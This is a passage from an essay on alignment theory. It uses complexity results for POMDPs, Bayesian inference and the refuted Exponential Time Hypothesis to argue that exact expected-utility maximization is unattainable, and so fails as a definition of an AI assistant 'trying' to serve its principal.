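| A probability given one reliable observation | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A probability given a few observations, with *B* bounded | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| A probability given any number of observations, with *B* bounded | NP-hard | NP-hard |

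An agent might instead act on the single most probable explanation of what it has seen, but finding that explanation is no easier in general. *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* (Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi) proves that finding it, or one nearly as probable, remains NP-hard even when no probability in the network is extreme. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout) argues that finding a close explanation is also intractable in general under other measures of closeness, such as how many variable values it shares with the best explanation or how it ranks among all explanations.

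### Planning close to the best value

For planning, the question is whether an agent can efficiently find an epsilon-optimal policy. The original formula game doesn't settle this because the difference between success and failure can be tiny, but repeating the game makes the difference large.

Take a 3-SAT formula with *m* clauses and let the agent set all the variables. As before, chance picks a test clause that the agent never sees, so the agent can be certain of success if the formula is satisfiable and otherwise fails with probability at least 1/*m*. Now repeat the game 7*m* times with a new test clause each time, tell the agent nothing about the results, and pay 1 unit only if it succeeds in every round. For an unsatisfiable formula, its chance of being paid is at most

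$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{7m} < e^{-7} \approx 0.0009$$

Finally, suppose the agent can also decline at the start and receive 0.5 for certain. It should play if the formula is satisfiable and decline if not, and the wrong choice loses at least 0.499 out of a possible 1. An agent that always came within 0.49 of the best value would solve 3-SAT with its first action. The repeated game needs only a polynomial number of states, because the state just has to include a count of the rounds. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time agent can guarantee even this loose margin in every POMDP.

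*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) credits Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) with showing that planning to within a factor of the best value is hard. It cites Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) for the hardness of planning to within a fixed margin of the best value. Mundhenk and colleagues proved in 2000 that the search is also NP-hard when a designer tries to simplify it by allowing only policies that react to the latest observation alone.

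### Worlds that reveal enough

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi also found a condition under which approximate planning takes only quasipolynomial time, roughly *n* to the power of log *n*. For *n* = 1,000 this is about 10³⁰, far more than a polynomial such as *n*³ but far less than 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰¹.

Their condition, observability, requires that different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. If *p* and *q* are two belief states, and *Kp* and *Kq* are the probabilities of the observations that they imply, then

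$$\lVert Kp - Kq \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert p - q \rVert_1$$

for some fixed γ above 0, where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Observations then correct a mistaken belief quickly, so the distant past soon stops mattering and the agent can plan from a short recent history.

Even a simple model can fail this condition. In the file problem, a principal who wants file A deleted answers "A" 85% of the time, and one who wants B deleted answers "A" 15% of the time. If these were the only states, γ would be 0.7. But after a deletion, the model produces either name with equal probability. An agent that is certain it has deleted a file therefore predicts the same answers as one that has deleted nothing and has no idea which file to delete, so γ is 0. Adding a third observation, "deleted", repairs the model. In general, observability requires at least as many possible observations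 as states.

Dobson and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition, decodability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ in every state. The original file problem meets this condition, because one such rule is right about 46% of the time in each of the three states. If the observation is "A", the rule guesses "A is unwanted" 54% of the time and "done" otherwise. If it is "B", the rule guesses "B is unwanted" and "done" in the same proportions.

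An agent that knew which guesses were right could forget everything that happened before the latest one. The agent doesn't know this, but at least one recent guess is very likely to be right. When ρ is 1/2, for example, the probability that at least one of the last ten is right is 99.9%. The algorithm of Dobson and colleagues therefore stores the last few actions, observations and guesses, along with a probability distribution over how many steps ago the last correct guess was. This summary is nearly as good as the full belief state, even where events in the distant past still matter. Rounding the probabilities leaves a manageable number of summaries, so the algorithm can work backward from the last step.

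With *A* actions, *O* observations, *S* states, a horizon of *H* steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its running time is at most a polynomial multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{C_1\, A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)\,/\,\rho}$$

where *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are constants. This is a statement about growth and not a recipe for small problems. For the file problem with ten steps and an epsilon of 0.1, setting the constants to 1 gives more than 10³² operations, while an exhaustive search has only about 60 million branches.

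Because ρ is in the exponent of the running time, it must not shrink as the number of states grows. A blind guess among *S* states is right with probability 1/*S*, so every POMDP is decodable to some degree, but a ρ that small makes the running time exponential in *S*. With *O* possible observations, ρ is at most *O*/*S*, however good the rule for guessing the state. In the repeated formula game, the agent observes nothing about its test clause, so with 1,000 clauses ρ is at most 1/1,000. In the Minecraft experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant had to infer which of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals was the right one. Even if each observation could take a million values, ρ would be at most 10⁻³⁹⁴.

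Still, the condition has practical advantages. It restricts only the observations, so the state can change in any way. Dobson and colleagues point out that people can often improve what they observe when they can't alter how the world works. For instance, an assistant's designers could let it ask clearer questions. They could also calculate ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Golowich and colleagues proved that no much faster algorithm exists for such worlds if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, but Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm has since refuted that hypothesis, so the question remains open.

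Decodable worlds also show how much approximation can help. Bovy and colleagues proved that exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard even when the agent sees the true state half the time. Such a world is 1/2-decodable, so an agent can find an epsilon-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time.

### Approximation or restriction

Cognitive scientists have had a version of this debate about the human mind. Many of them model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and respond to the objection that such inference is intractable by saying that the brain only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, replies that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability." Its example is the most probable explanation, which is NP-hard to find. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation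 that is nearly as probable or, for any threshold between 0 and 1, one whose probability is at least that high.

They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well in practice. They attribute this to modelers testing the algorithms on a limited set of inputs for which the problem happens to be tractable, even though the theory is stated for all possible inputs. They recommend stating the restriction openly. If a network has low treewidth, for example, the brain could find the most probable explanation exactly, and modelers would not need to appeal to approximation.

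The best reply is that an agent only has to act well in the world it inhabits, and that in many worlds restricting the problem isn't enough without approximation. Decodability makes approximate planning feasible while exact planning stays hard. Dagum and Chavez found a similar result for inference. They measure the total strength of the dependences in a network by computing a ratio like the one in *B* for each unobserved variable and multiplying the ratios. Exact inference is NP-hard even for networks in which this product is only slightly above 1, but their approximate algorithm takes polynomial time as long as the product grows no faster than a polynomial. For probabilities without evidence, sampling gives estimates within a fixed margin on every network. Kwisthout and colleagues are right that approximation needs a supporting assumption in general, but the assumption can be much weaker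 than one that makes exact computation feasible.

An agent's designers would then need to know whether the assumption holds. They can check decodability if they can list the states and observations. The product that Dagum and Chavez use is harder to check, because it depends on the evidence and calculating it normally requires the probabilities the agent is trying to estimate.

Many methods that work well in practice come with no such assumption and no guarantee. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* distinguishes methods whose bounds on a probability always hold, methods whose bounds hold with high probability, and best-effort methods, which may sometimes do badly. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, is a best-effort method. The best expected utility achievable in its game is unknown, so nobody can tell whether it comes within epsilon of that value,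 as a relaxed standard would require, or falls far short.

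## What the theorems assume

Every hardness result in the earlier sections includes a proven reduction. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved, for example, that an agent that always planned optimally with hidden state could solve every problem in PSPACE. To conclude that no efficient agent always plans optimally, we must also assume that some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved. Some theorems need no such assumption. A few others relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI models disproved in October 2026.

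| Limit on the agent | Conjecture it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| No program always decides whether some policy for an endless POMDP beats a given threshold | None |
| No program can update on every exact real-number observation | None |
| No program computes Solomonoff's prior, or a policy that is optimal under AIXI's | None |
| No polynomial-time method solves planning problems that are complete for EXP, such as fully observed planning with the horizon written in binary | None |
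| No polynomial-time method decides how well two agents with separate information can do (NEXP-complete) | None |
| No polynomial-time method plans optimally for a few steps with hidden state | P differs from PSPACE |
| No polynomial-time method does exact inference, or always bets correctly on a general formula | P differs from PP |
| No polynomial-time method approximates every conditional probability, or always maximizes utility for a principal who is risk-averse about total income | P differs from NP |
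| No policy of polynomial size and speed acts optimally in every POMDP | No compact 3-SAT solvers exist |
| No algorithm handles arbitrary networks of large treewidth efficiently | ETH (false) |
| Approximate planning in observable worlds cannot take much less than quasipolynomial time | ETH (false) |
| Maximization is intractable once a utility function's Hadwiger number grows faster than the logarithm of the number of goods | A version of ETH (false) |

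The results marked "none" still idealize the agent's situation. They involve an endless run, an observation with infinitely many digits, a prior over all programs, or a plan with exponentially many steps. The NEXP result comes closest to ordinary work because it applies to two agents with separate information even on a short task.

If P differs from NP, it also differs from PP and PSPACE, because PP contains NP and PSPACE contains PP. ETH is stronger than all three of these conjectures, and it could be false even if they are true.

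### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999, building on their work with Francis Zane. It states that for some fixed *c* above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on some formulas with *n* variables. The known algorithms fitted this. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69*n*), which is much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments but still exponential.

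OpenAI announced a disproof on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published another the next day. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found its algorithm on October 16 with no human input, in the course of writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether there are any. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

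$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/ \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where each *O* hides a constant. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed gets ever closer to 2ⁿ as clauses get longer.

The exponent is *n* times a fraction that shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*, which is enough to refute ETH. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 3/4 when *n* is 2⁶⁴, 1/2 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) and 1/16 when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

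The real algorithm saves time only on larger formulas. Szeider calculated that the threshold for the better version is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2 to the power of ten billion. No computer could store a formula of either size.

Other researchers simplified the argument. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the conjecture, agreed to study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams.

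### Which results lost their support

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that an efficient algorithm for arbitrary networks of large treewidth would make ETH false. If ETH is false, their theorem is still correct, but it gives no reason to think that no such algorithm exists. The same is true of the lower bound that Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi gave for planning in observable worlds, and of Camara's threshold for how many goods can interact.

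Many results unrelated to agents also relied on ETH. It implied, for example, that nobody could do much better than exhaustive search at finding a group of *k* mutual friends among *n* people, at least as *k* grows. Such claims may all still be true, as Computational Complexity points out, but they need new proofs or weaker assumptions. The advice to keep an agent's networks at low treewidth still stands, since it comes from how the known methods work and not from ETH.

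The results about NP-, #P- and PSPACE-hardness still hold because they concern polynomial time, and subexponential time can be far longer than polynomial time. An algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps needs about 10³⁰ steps when *n* is 10,000, and OpenAI's bound grows much faster than 2^√*n*. To undermine the results about trained policies, compact 3-SAT solvers would also have to run in polynomial time.

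The new algorithms make exact inference easier in principle. They count satisfying assignments, so an agent could now use them to compute the output's probability in Cooper's network in subexponential time. The problem remains #P-hard, however, and the algorithms save no time on any network that fits in a computer.

OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. The best algorithms for finding a short traveling-salesman tour of *n* cities take roughly 2ⁿ steps. A natural translation into 3-SAT has a variable for each statement "city *i* is stop number *j*", which makes at least *n*² variables. For 20 cities, that is at least 400 variables, so even a 3-SAT algorithm that halved the exponent would need 2²⁰⁰ steps, compared with roughly 2²⁰ for the best direct algorithms. Getting subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way would require solving 3-SAT with *m* variables in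 time 2 to the power of *m*^*o*(1), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *m*. OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than that. It also doesn't apply to the quantified formulas behind the PSPACE results.

### P versus NP in December 2026

Whether P equals NP was still an open question when Lance Fortnow wrote about it on Computational Complexity on December 3, 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, according to *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Fortnow agrees, because an efficient way to find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack doesn't seem possible, but he calls this a belief, not a proof.

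After the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was refuted, Scott Aaronson lowered his probability that P differs from NP only from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% after two proofs of a related conjecture, as he explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Both proofs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, appeared on November 23, 2026. They show that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. The result concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant with polynomially many operations, but the proofs show that computing the permanent this way takes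 more than polynomially many.

Computing the permanent is a counting problem, like exact inference. In a table where 1 means a worker can do a job and 0 means they can't, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. But the theorem doesn't show that counting is intractable for computers, because an ordinary program can also compare numbers, inspect their digits and branch on the result.

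The proven bound is also modest. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as *n* raised to a power proportional to the cube root of log *n*. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithm is natural, that power is only 2.4 for a table with a million rows, and it reaches 10 at about 10⁴³⁴ rows. The best known circuits need about 2ⁿ operations.

Experts disagree about how long P versus NP will stay open. Fortnow doesn't expect people or machines to find a proof in his lifetime. After OpenAI's models had settled two more old questions about lower bounds in one evening, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt "in [his] bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

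A proof that P differs from NP would make the rows of the table that depend on NP, PP and PSPACE unconditional. If P = NP, approximate inference would take polynomial time in principle, but exact inference and planning with hidden state could still be intractable, because nobody has shown that P = NP implies P = PP or P = PSPACE.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

One objection to all of these results is that they describe the worst case. Programs often solve or closely approximate practical instances of satisfiability, scheduling and the traveling salesman problem. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) suggests treating NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches. Fortnow added in 2026 that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work fine on every problem people care about.

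This is a good reason to keep building useful agents, but it doesn't help an agent meet the exact standard, which allows no exceptions. Ordinary work can also contain very hard cases. Suppose an assistant's principal has lost the key to an encrypted archive and asks whether to delete it. The assistant initially considers all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible keys equally likely. Only one of them turns the archive into readable text, so Bayes' rule puts almost all of the credence on that key. An exact maximizer would therefore choose as if it had read the archive. An assistant that can't break the encryption has to guess, so it fails the standard.

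The example needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because encryption is secure only if typical keys, not just a few, are hard to find. According to Basu and Sabin, no AI had publicly broken widely used encryption as of late November 2026. But Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the labs had unpublished results in cryptography, though he was unsure what they were.

Solutions to planning problems can also be harder to check than solutions to satisfiability problems. When a solver finds a satisfying assignment, anyone can check it quickly. If there were always a short, easily checked proof that a POMDP has a policy of a given value, NP would equal PSPACE, which few complexity theorists expect. An agent could therefore plan perfectly in most ordinary cases without being able to show that it had done so in any particular case.

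### Problems of a fixed size

Another objection is that these theorems describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they cannot show that any particular problem is too hard to solve in practice. Even if P differs from PSPACE, a program might quickly find a perfect plan for every POMDP small enough to store on Earth and slow down only on larger ones. OpenAI's algorithm from the ETH episode saves time only on formulas too long for any computer to store, and a hardness result could in principle matter just as little at realistic sizes. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

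Mathematicians can sometimes prove limits for inputs of a fixed size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that, for a certain logical language, any circuit that correctly decides every formula of up to 610 characters needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, more than would fit in the known universe. But deciding truth in that language is far harder than any problem in PSPACE, and no comparable theorem exists for planning over a few steps.

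So the objection is correct within limits. The evidence that an agent cannot plan exactly for 50 steps in a messy world is that every known general method would take too long, and nobody has found a better one in decades of trying. The theorems show why a better general method would be astonishing, but they don't give the size at which planning becomes infeasible.

### Finite machines

A more radical objection to the undecidability results is that every real computer has finite memory, and no yes-or-no question about a finite machine is undecidable. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so it must either halt or repeat a state within that many steps. A second machine could determine whether the first halts by running it and counting its steps. The count would fit in another gigabyte, but the process could take around 10^2,400,000,000 steps.

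The planning problems with seven hidden states also become decidable if the agent rounds its credences to a fixed precision, because some finite table then gives the right answer to all of them. But the undecidability theorem rules out any single method of filling in the table for every level of precision.

Turing's argument also has a version for finite machines. Let A be any agent that takes at most *t* steps to choose between two doors. We can build a world that runs A on a full description of that world, then puts a reward of 1 behind the door A does not choose. This is possible because a program can contain a description of itself. Nothing in this world is random, hidden or infinite, yet A gets 0 when the other door would have given it 1. The world has to compute for slightly longer than A does, so an agent with more time could find the reward, but that agent would fail in a world of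 the same kind that computes for longer still.

The time hierarchy theorem rests on the same idea as testing an agent in a world built to defeat it. Such a test may seem unfair, but reductions carry the difficulty over to planning problems defined without reference to any agent. Exact planning with a horizon written in binary therefore provably takes more than polynomial time, even though every such problem is finite and decidable.

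The finite-machine objection succeeds when people cite the undecidability theorems, as they often do, to prove that a particular assistant with a known lifespan and limited precision can't find its best policy. A program with enough time could find that policy, so the case against exact maximization for such an assistant depends on how long the computation would take.

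## Whether an unreachable standard fails as a standard

If no machine can always find the best policy, the exact standard looks useless as a definition of trying. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A definition of trying must count some buildable agents as trying.
2. The exact standard counts only agents that are optimal, by their own credences, on every problem in its scope.
3. No buildable agent is optimal on all of those problems.

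If all three are true, the exact standard is the wrong definition.

The argument is best read as a claim about general-purpose agents, because premise 3 is false for some narrow ones. The assistant that asks about two files until one leads by three meets the exact standard, and anyone could build it. A general-purpose assistant has credences about many tasks it might receive, and its policy has the highest expected utility only if it would handle each of them as well as possible. Otherwise, changing its behavior on one task would raise the policy's expected utility. If the tasks include every bet on a logical formula or every short planning problem with hidden state, the hardness theorems support premise 3. The undecidability theorems don't apply to an assistant with a known lifespan and limited precision, but finding its best policy may still take far too long.

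### Definitions that nothing meets

Premise 1 isn't true of definitions in general, since "perpetual-motion machine" has a clear definition even though no such machine exists. But people do try to do things every day. Christiano explained alignment using the example of a human assistant who works hard and sometimes misreads an instruction. No human assistant meets the exact standard, so a definition of trying that requires it would wrongly exclude the central case.

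One could give up the exact standard as a definition and keep it as an ideal that agents approach to different degrees. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) defends a similar view about beliefs. Many philosophers hold that credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. A coherent thinker is certain of every logical truth, but *Settling the Unsettled* points out that most people would give an unproven theorem a credence of about 0.5. Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) notes that the usual framework sorts credences only into coherent and incoherent. Every human being, sensible or confused, then falls into the same class. Her solution is to measure degrees of incoherence and explain why less is better.

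Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that a parcel will arrive today and 0.5 that it won't, although the two should add up to 1. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. These credences can also lose the person money. If they pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the parcel arrives and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't, they spend 1.20 and get back 1 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

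| Credence that it arrives | Credence that it doesn't | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it doesn't | Certain loss on the tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.740 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | 0 |

Moving toward coherence can help an agent even if it never becomes fully coherent. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek describes Staffel's general result as showing that, for any incoherent credences, some nudge toward coherence is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change before it shows that the nudge makes credences better at representing the world and guiding action.

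The thinker still has to find the right adjustment, which is easy for two credences but can be very hard for more. Suppose an agent treats the coins in Cooper's network as fair and independent, and has a credence of 0.3 in the output. Its degree of incoherence depends on the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so measuring it exactly would mean counting the satisfying assignments.

### A distance nobody can compute

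The natural measure of how far a policy is from the exact standard is its shortfall, the best achievable expected utility minus the policy's own. Often no feasible method can compute the best achievable value, and for some infinite-horizon problems no program can even approximate it. The shortfall is still a definite number, just as a program either halts or doesn't, even if nobody can find out which.

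Comparing two policies doesn't require the best value. If *V*\* is that value, by one set of credences and utilities, then

$$\big(V^* - EU(\pi_1)\big) - \big(V^* - EU(\pi_2)\big) = EU(\pi_2) - EU(\pi_1)$$

and *V*\* cancels out. Designers who can draw situations from the agent's prior and simulate its policy in them can estimate the right-hand side. About 18,400 runs per policy give each expected utility to within 1% of the range of utilities, with 95% confidence. They can often tell which of two assistants is closer to the ideal without knowing how far away either one is.

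However, this comparison does not need the ideal, because ranking policies by expected utility gives the same order. Designers need the best achievable value only to decide whether an assistant is close enough to it, and they may have to settle for an upper bound on that value. In the file problem, an assistant that knew which file was unwanted would get 10 units, so no assistant can get more. An assistant that stops at a lead of two gets 4.0, so its shortfall is at most 6.0. The actual shortfall is 1.2, so such a loose bound gives designers little information.

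In Condon and Lipton's endless planning problems, even the loose bounds may never improve. An agent that takes a sure reward of 1/2 has a shortfall of 0 if a certain machine runs forever and almost 1/2 if the machine halts. The shortfall has a definite value, but its designers have no general method for determining which of the two it is.

Where the optimum is known, a better use of the ideal is to help find what limits an agent. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) suggests in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that scientists build optimal models of cognition partly to find systematic gaps between ideal and observed behavior, which can reveal a limit on the thinker's resources. An assistant that always stops at a lead of two behaves as an exact maximizer would if each question cost between about 1.8 and 7.8 units instead of 1. An engineer who noticed this might look for a cost that the model left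 out, such as the time the assistant spends reading each answer.

### A criterion without a procedure

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics objected that nobody can work out the consequences of every option before acting. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Eggleston (2014) explains in *Act utilitarianism* that indirect utilitarians like Hare or Railton build their theories on this distinction. For example, a person might keep promises out of habit, even if keeping them is right because of the good it does. Brad Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

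Exact expected-utility maximization could serve as a criterion that specifies which policy is best for the principal, while the assistant itself follows simple rules. The theorems don't count against this use, because they limit the procedures an agent can carry out.

Bales's distinction keeps the exact standard but changes what it is used for. A utilitarian can accept that people nearly always fall short of the best act, but would find it much harder to accept that nobody ever tries to help anyone. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may do the wrong thing by any criterion and still be trying to cure the patient. The distinction explains how the best policy can be well defined when nobody can find it, but it leaves open what makes an agent count as trying.

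The agent's own credences are also an odd basis for a criterion meant only to evaluate choices, not to guide them. Hooker distinguishes consequentialism based on actual consequences from consequentialism based on expected value. Expected value is appealing partly because people can act on it without knowing the future. That advantage is much weaker if they can't compute the expected value either.

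### "Ought implies can"

A principle usually credited to Kant holds that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. *A Framework for Theories of Bounded Rationality* (1993), a doctoral dissertation, applies this principle to optimization. It argues that impossibility results from several disciplines have shown perfect rationality to be strictly impossible, that the impossible can't be obligatory, and that perfect rationality is therefore unsuitable even as an ideal.

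"Ought implies can" does not by itself rule out an unreachable standard. Nobody has a duty to be perfectly healthy, but perfect health still gives medicine a direction. Similarly, exact expected-utility maximization defines what it is for an agent to try, without making that a duty. The principle applies only once someone adds that designers ought to build agents that try to serve their principals. Under the exact definition, designers would then have a duty to build something impossible. The duty is more plausible than the definition, so this conflict is a reason to drop the definition.

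"Can" is also ambiguous here. An agent facing two doors is always able to open the better one, but it may have no way to pick that door reliably. The exact standard therefore requires something the agent can do in any single decision, and it becomes impossible to meet only when a program has to get every decision right. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that a theory of AI should judge programs, because programs generate actions and designers control programs. They object that perfect rationality imposes "fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements", since choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They also argue that getting the right answer eventually isn't enough, giving the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They add that system builders often ignored the theory as a result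 and relied on trial and error.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak had already criticized the same ideal in *Minimal Rationality* (1981), as an account of what it takes to have beliefs and desires at all. (A book with the same title followed in 1986.) Cherniak starts from what he calls the finitary predicament, which is that every human has limited memory and time. Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would have these limits.

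Cherniak's main example comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. To find a hidden photograph, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and his opponent runs to save the photograph. Holmes can predict this because the opponent wants the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, the opponent, who is surely sometimes forgetful, would have none, and the prediction would have no basis. If it required no rationality, any behavior would be as likely as any other. Cherniak concludes that an agent must attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that look appropriate by its own beliefs and desires. Trying seems to need a similar condition, since we also attribute it to people to explain what they do.

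Cherniak adds that even aiming at the ideal would be irrational for a finite creature, because it usually has better uses for its time. For example, an assistant that spent a year looking for the best restaurant for tonight's dinner would serve its principal badly.

Cherniak argues that in many situations the ideal relates to real agents as phlogiston theory relates to real gases. He is answering a possible defense that it resembles the ideal gas laws, which describe no real gas exactly but come close. When finding the best action requires a very hard proof, an agent may be no more likely to choose that action than if it picked at random. Clifford Hooker's *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994) distinguishes idealizations that simplify only in degree, and reversibly, from those that are irreversible and degenerate. By that test the exact standard is a mixed case. When rewards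 are discounted, the loss from looking only a limited distance ahead shrinks at a known rate as the agent looks further, much as a gas behaves more like an ideal one at lower pressure. No such rate exists when the task is to reach a goal with no time limit.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* places Cherniak among those who respond to cognitive limits by changing the standard of rationality. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky instead kept the standard and studied how people fail to meet it. Keeping the standard makes sense for rationality, because people can be irrational and still be people, but it makes less sense for trying, because failing a standard for trying means not trying at all.

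### Trying the impossible

For centuries people tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Thomas Hobbes published several attempts. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it can't be done, but nobody infers that Hobbes wasn't trying. So someone can try to do something without succeeding, even when it's impossible. If this is right, the exact standard is wrong about trying even where an agent could meet it, because the standard, as premise 2 describes it, requires the agent to succeed at maximizing.

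What an agent thinks is best can differ from what follows from its credences after unlimited computation, and the exact standard requires the agent to choose the second. A defender would be confusing the two if they answered that the agent doesn't have to succeed in the world, only to choose what is best by its own lights, and that anyone who is trying does that. Squaring the circle is impossible, so it happens in none of the situations to which a coherent agent gives any credence. By the exact standard, an hour spent on squaring the circle for its own sake is therefore a waste, whatever the agent's prior, and the formula cannot represent Hobbes as trying to do it.

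Mathematics has a similar case. When Cherniak wrote, many mathematicians had long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory. They hadn't found out, but nobody thought this meant they didn't accept the axioms.

The exact standard allows for an assistant's ignorance of the facts but not for its ignorance of which plan is best given its beliefs. The assistant that wrongly trusts all of its principal's answers meets the standard, while an assistant with accurate credences fails it by choosing a plan slightly worse than the best one, even if finding the best one would take a billion years. Christiano's definition sets aside limits on both an assistant's knowledge and its ability, and it is hard to see why a mistake about the facts should be compatible with good motives if an unfinished calculation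 is not.

### Acting as if it maximized

An agent might act as if it maximized expected utility without calculating anything. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defended rational models of human thought this way, using David Marr's analogy that aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly, though birds know no aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine five possible meanings of "as if" and conclude that none removes the problem of intractability.

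| What "as if" might mean | Why the problem remains |
| --- | --- |
| Some physical process other than computation produces the behavior | No known physical process solves NP-hard problems efficiently |
| The calculation is unconscious, or spread over a neural network | The hardness results cover every algorithm, whatever form it takes |
| Evolution or learning worked out the answers in advance | People deal with an unlimited range of new inputs, so the answers could not all be in storage |
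| People use rules of thumb | They then compute a different function, which departs from the rational one on infinitely many inputs |
| People approximate the rational answer | Approximation is often intractable too, so anyone who relies on it has to show that it works in the case at hand |

Under the first meaning, some researchers have claimed, for example, that soap films quickly find the shortest network of lines connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues report that such claims have never held up. They also treat NP-hard problems as needing exponential time. This doesn't follow from the assumption that P differs from NP, but their argument requires only that polynomial time isn't enough.

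The appeal to "as if" helps even less for AI agents. The exact standard is already an "as if" standard, because it compares policies regardless of how agents arrive at them. The theorems rule out efficient machines that *behave* like exact maximizers on every problem, whatever their internal workings.

van Rooij and colleagues do accept one version. A function that is intractable in general may be tractable on the inputs that normally occur, and on those inputs people can act exactly as if they computed the general function. Birds fly well in ordinary weather and badly in a violent storm. An assistant could likewise be optimal on the problems it usually meets. This is a fair way to resist premise 3, because it narrows the scope. But the match holds only within the normal range, and outside it the assistant's behavior need not look anything like maximization. An assistant that received an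 unusually hard problem would stop counting as trying, though nothing about its aims had changed.

### Optimal by luck

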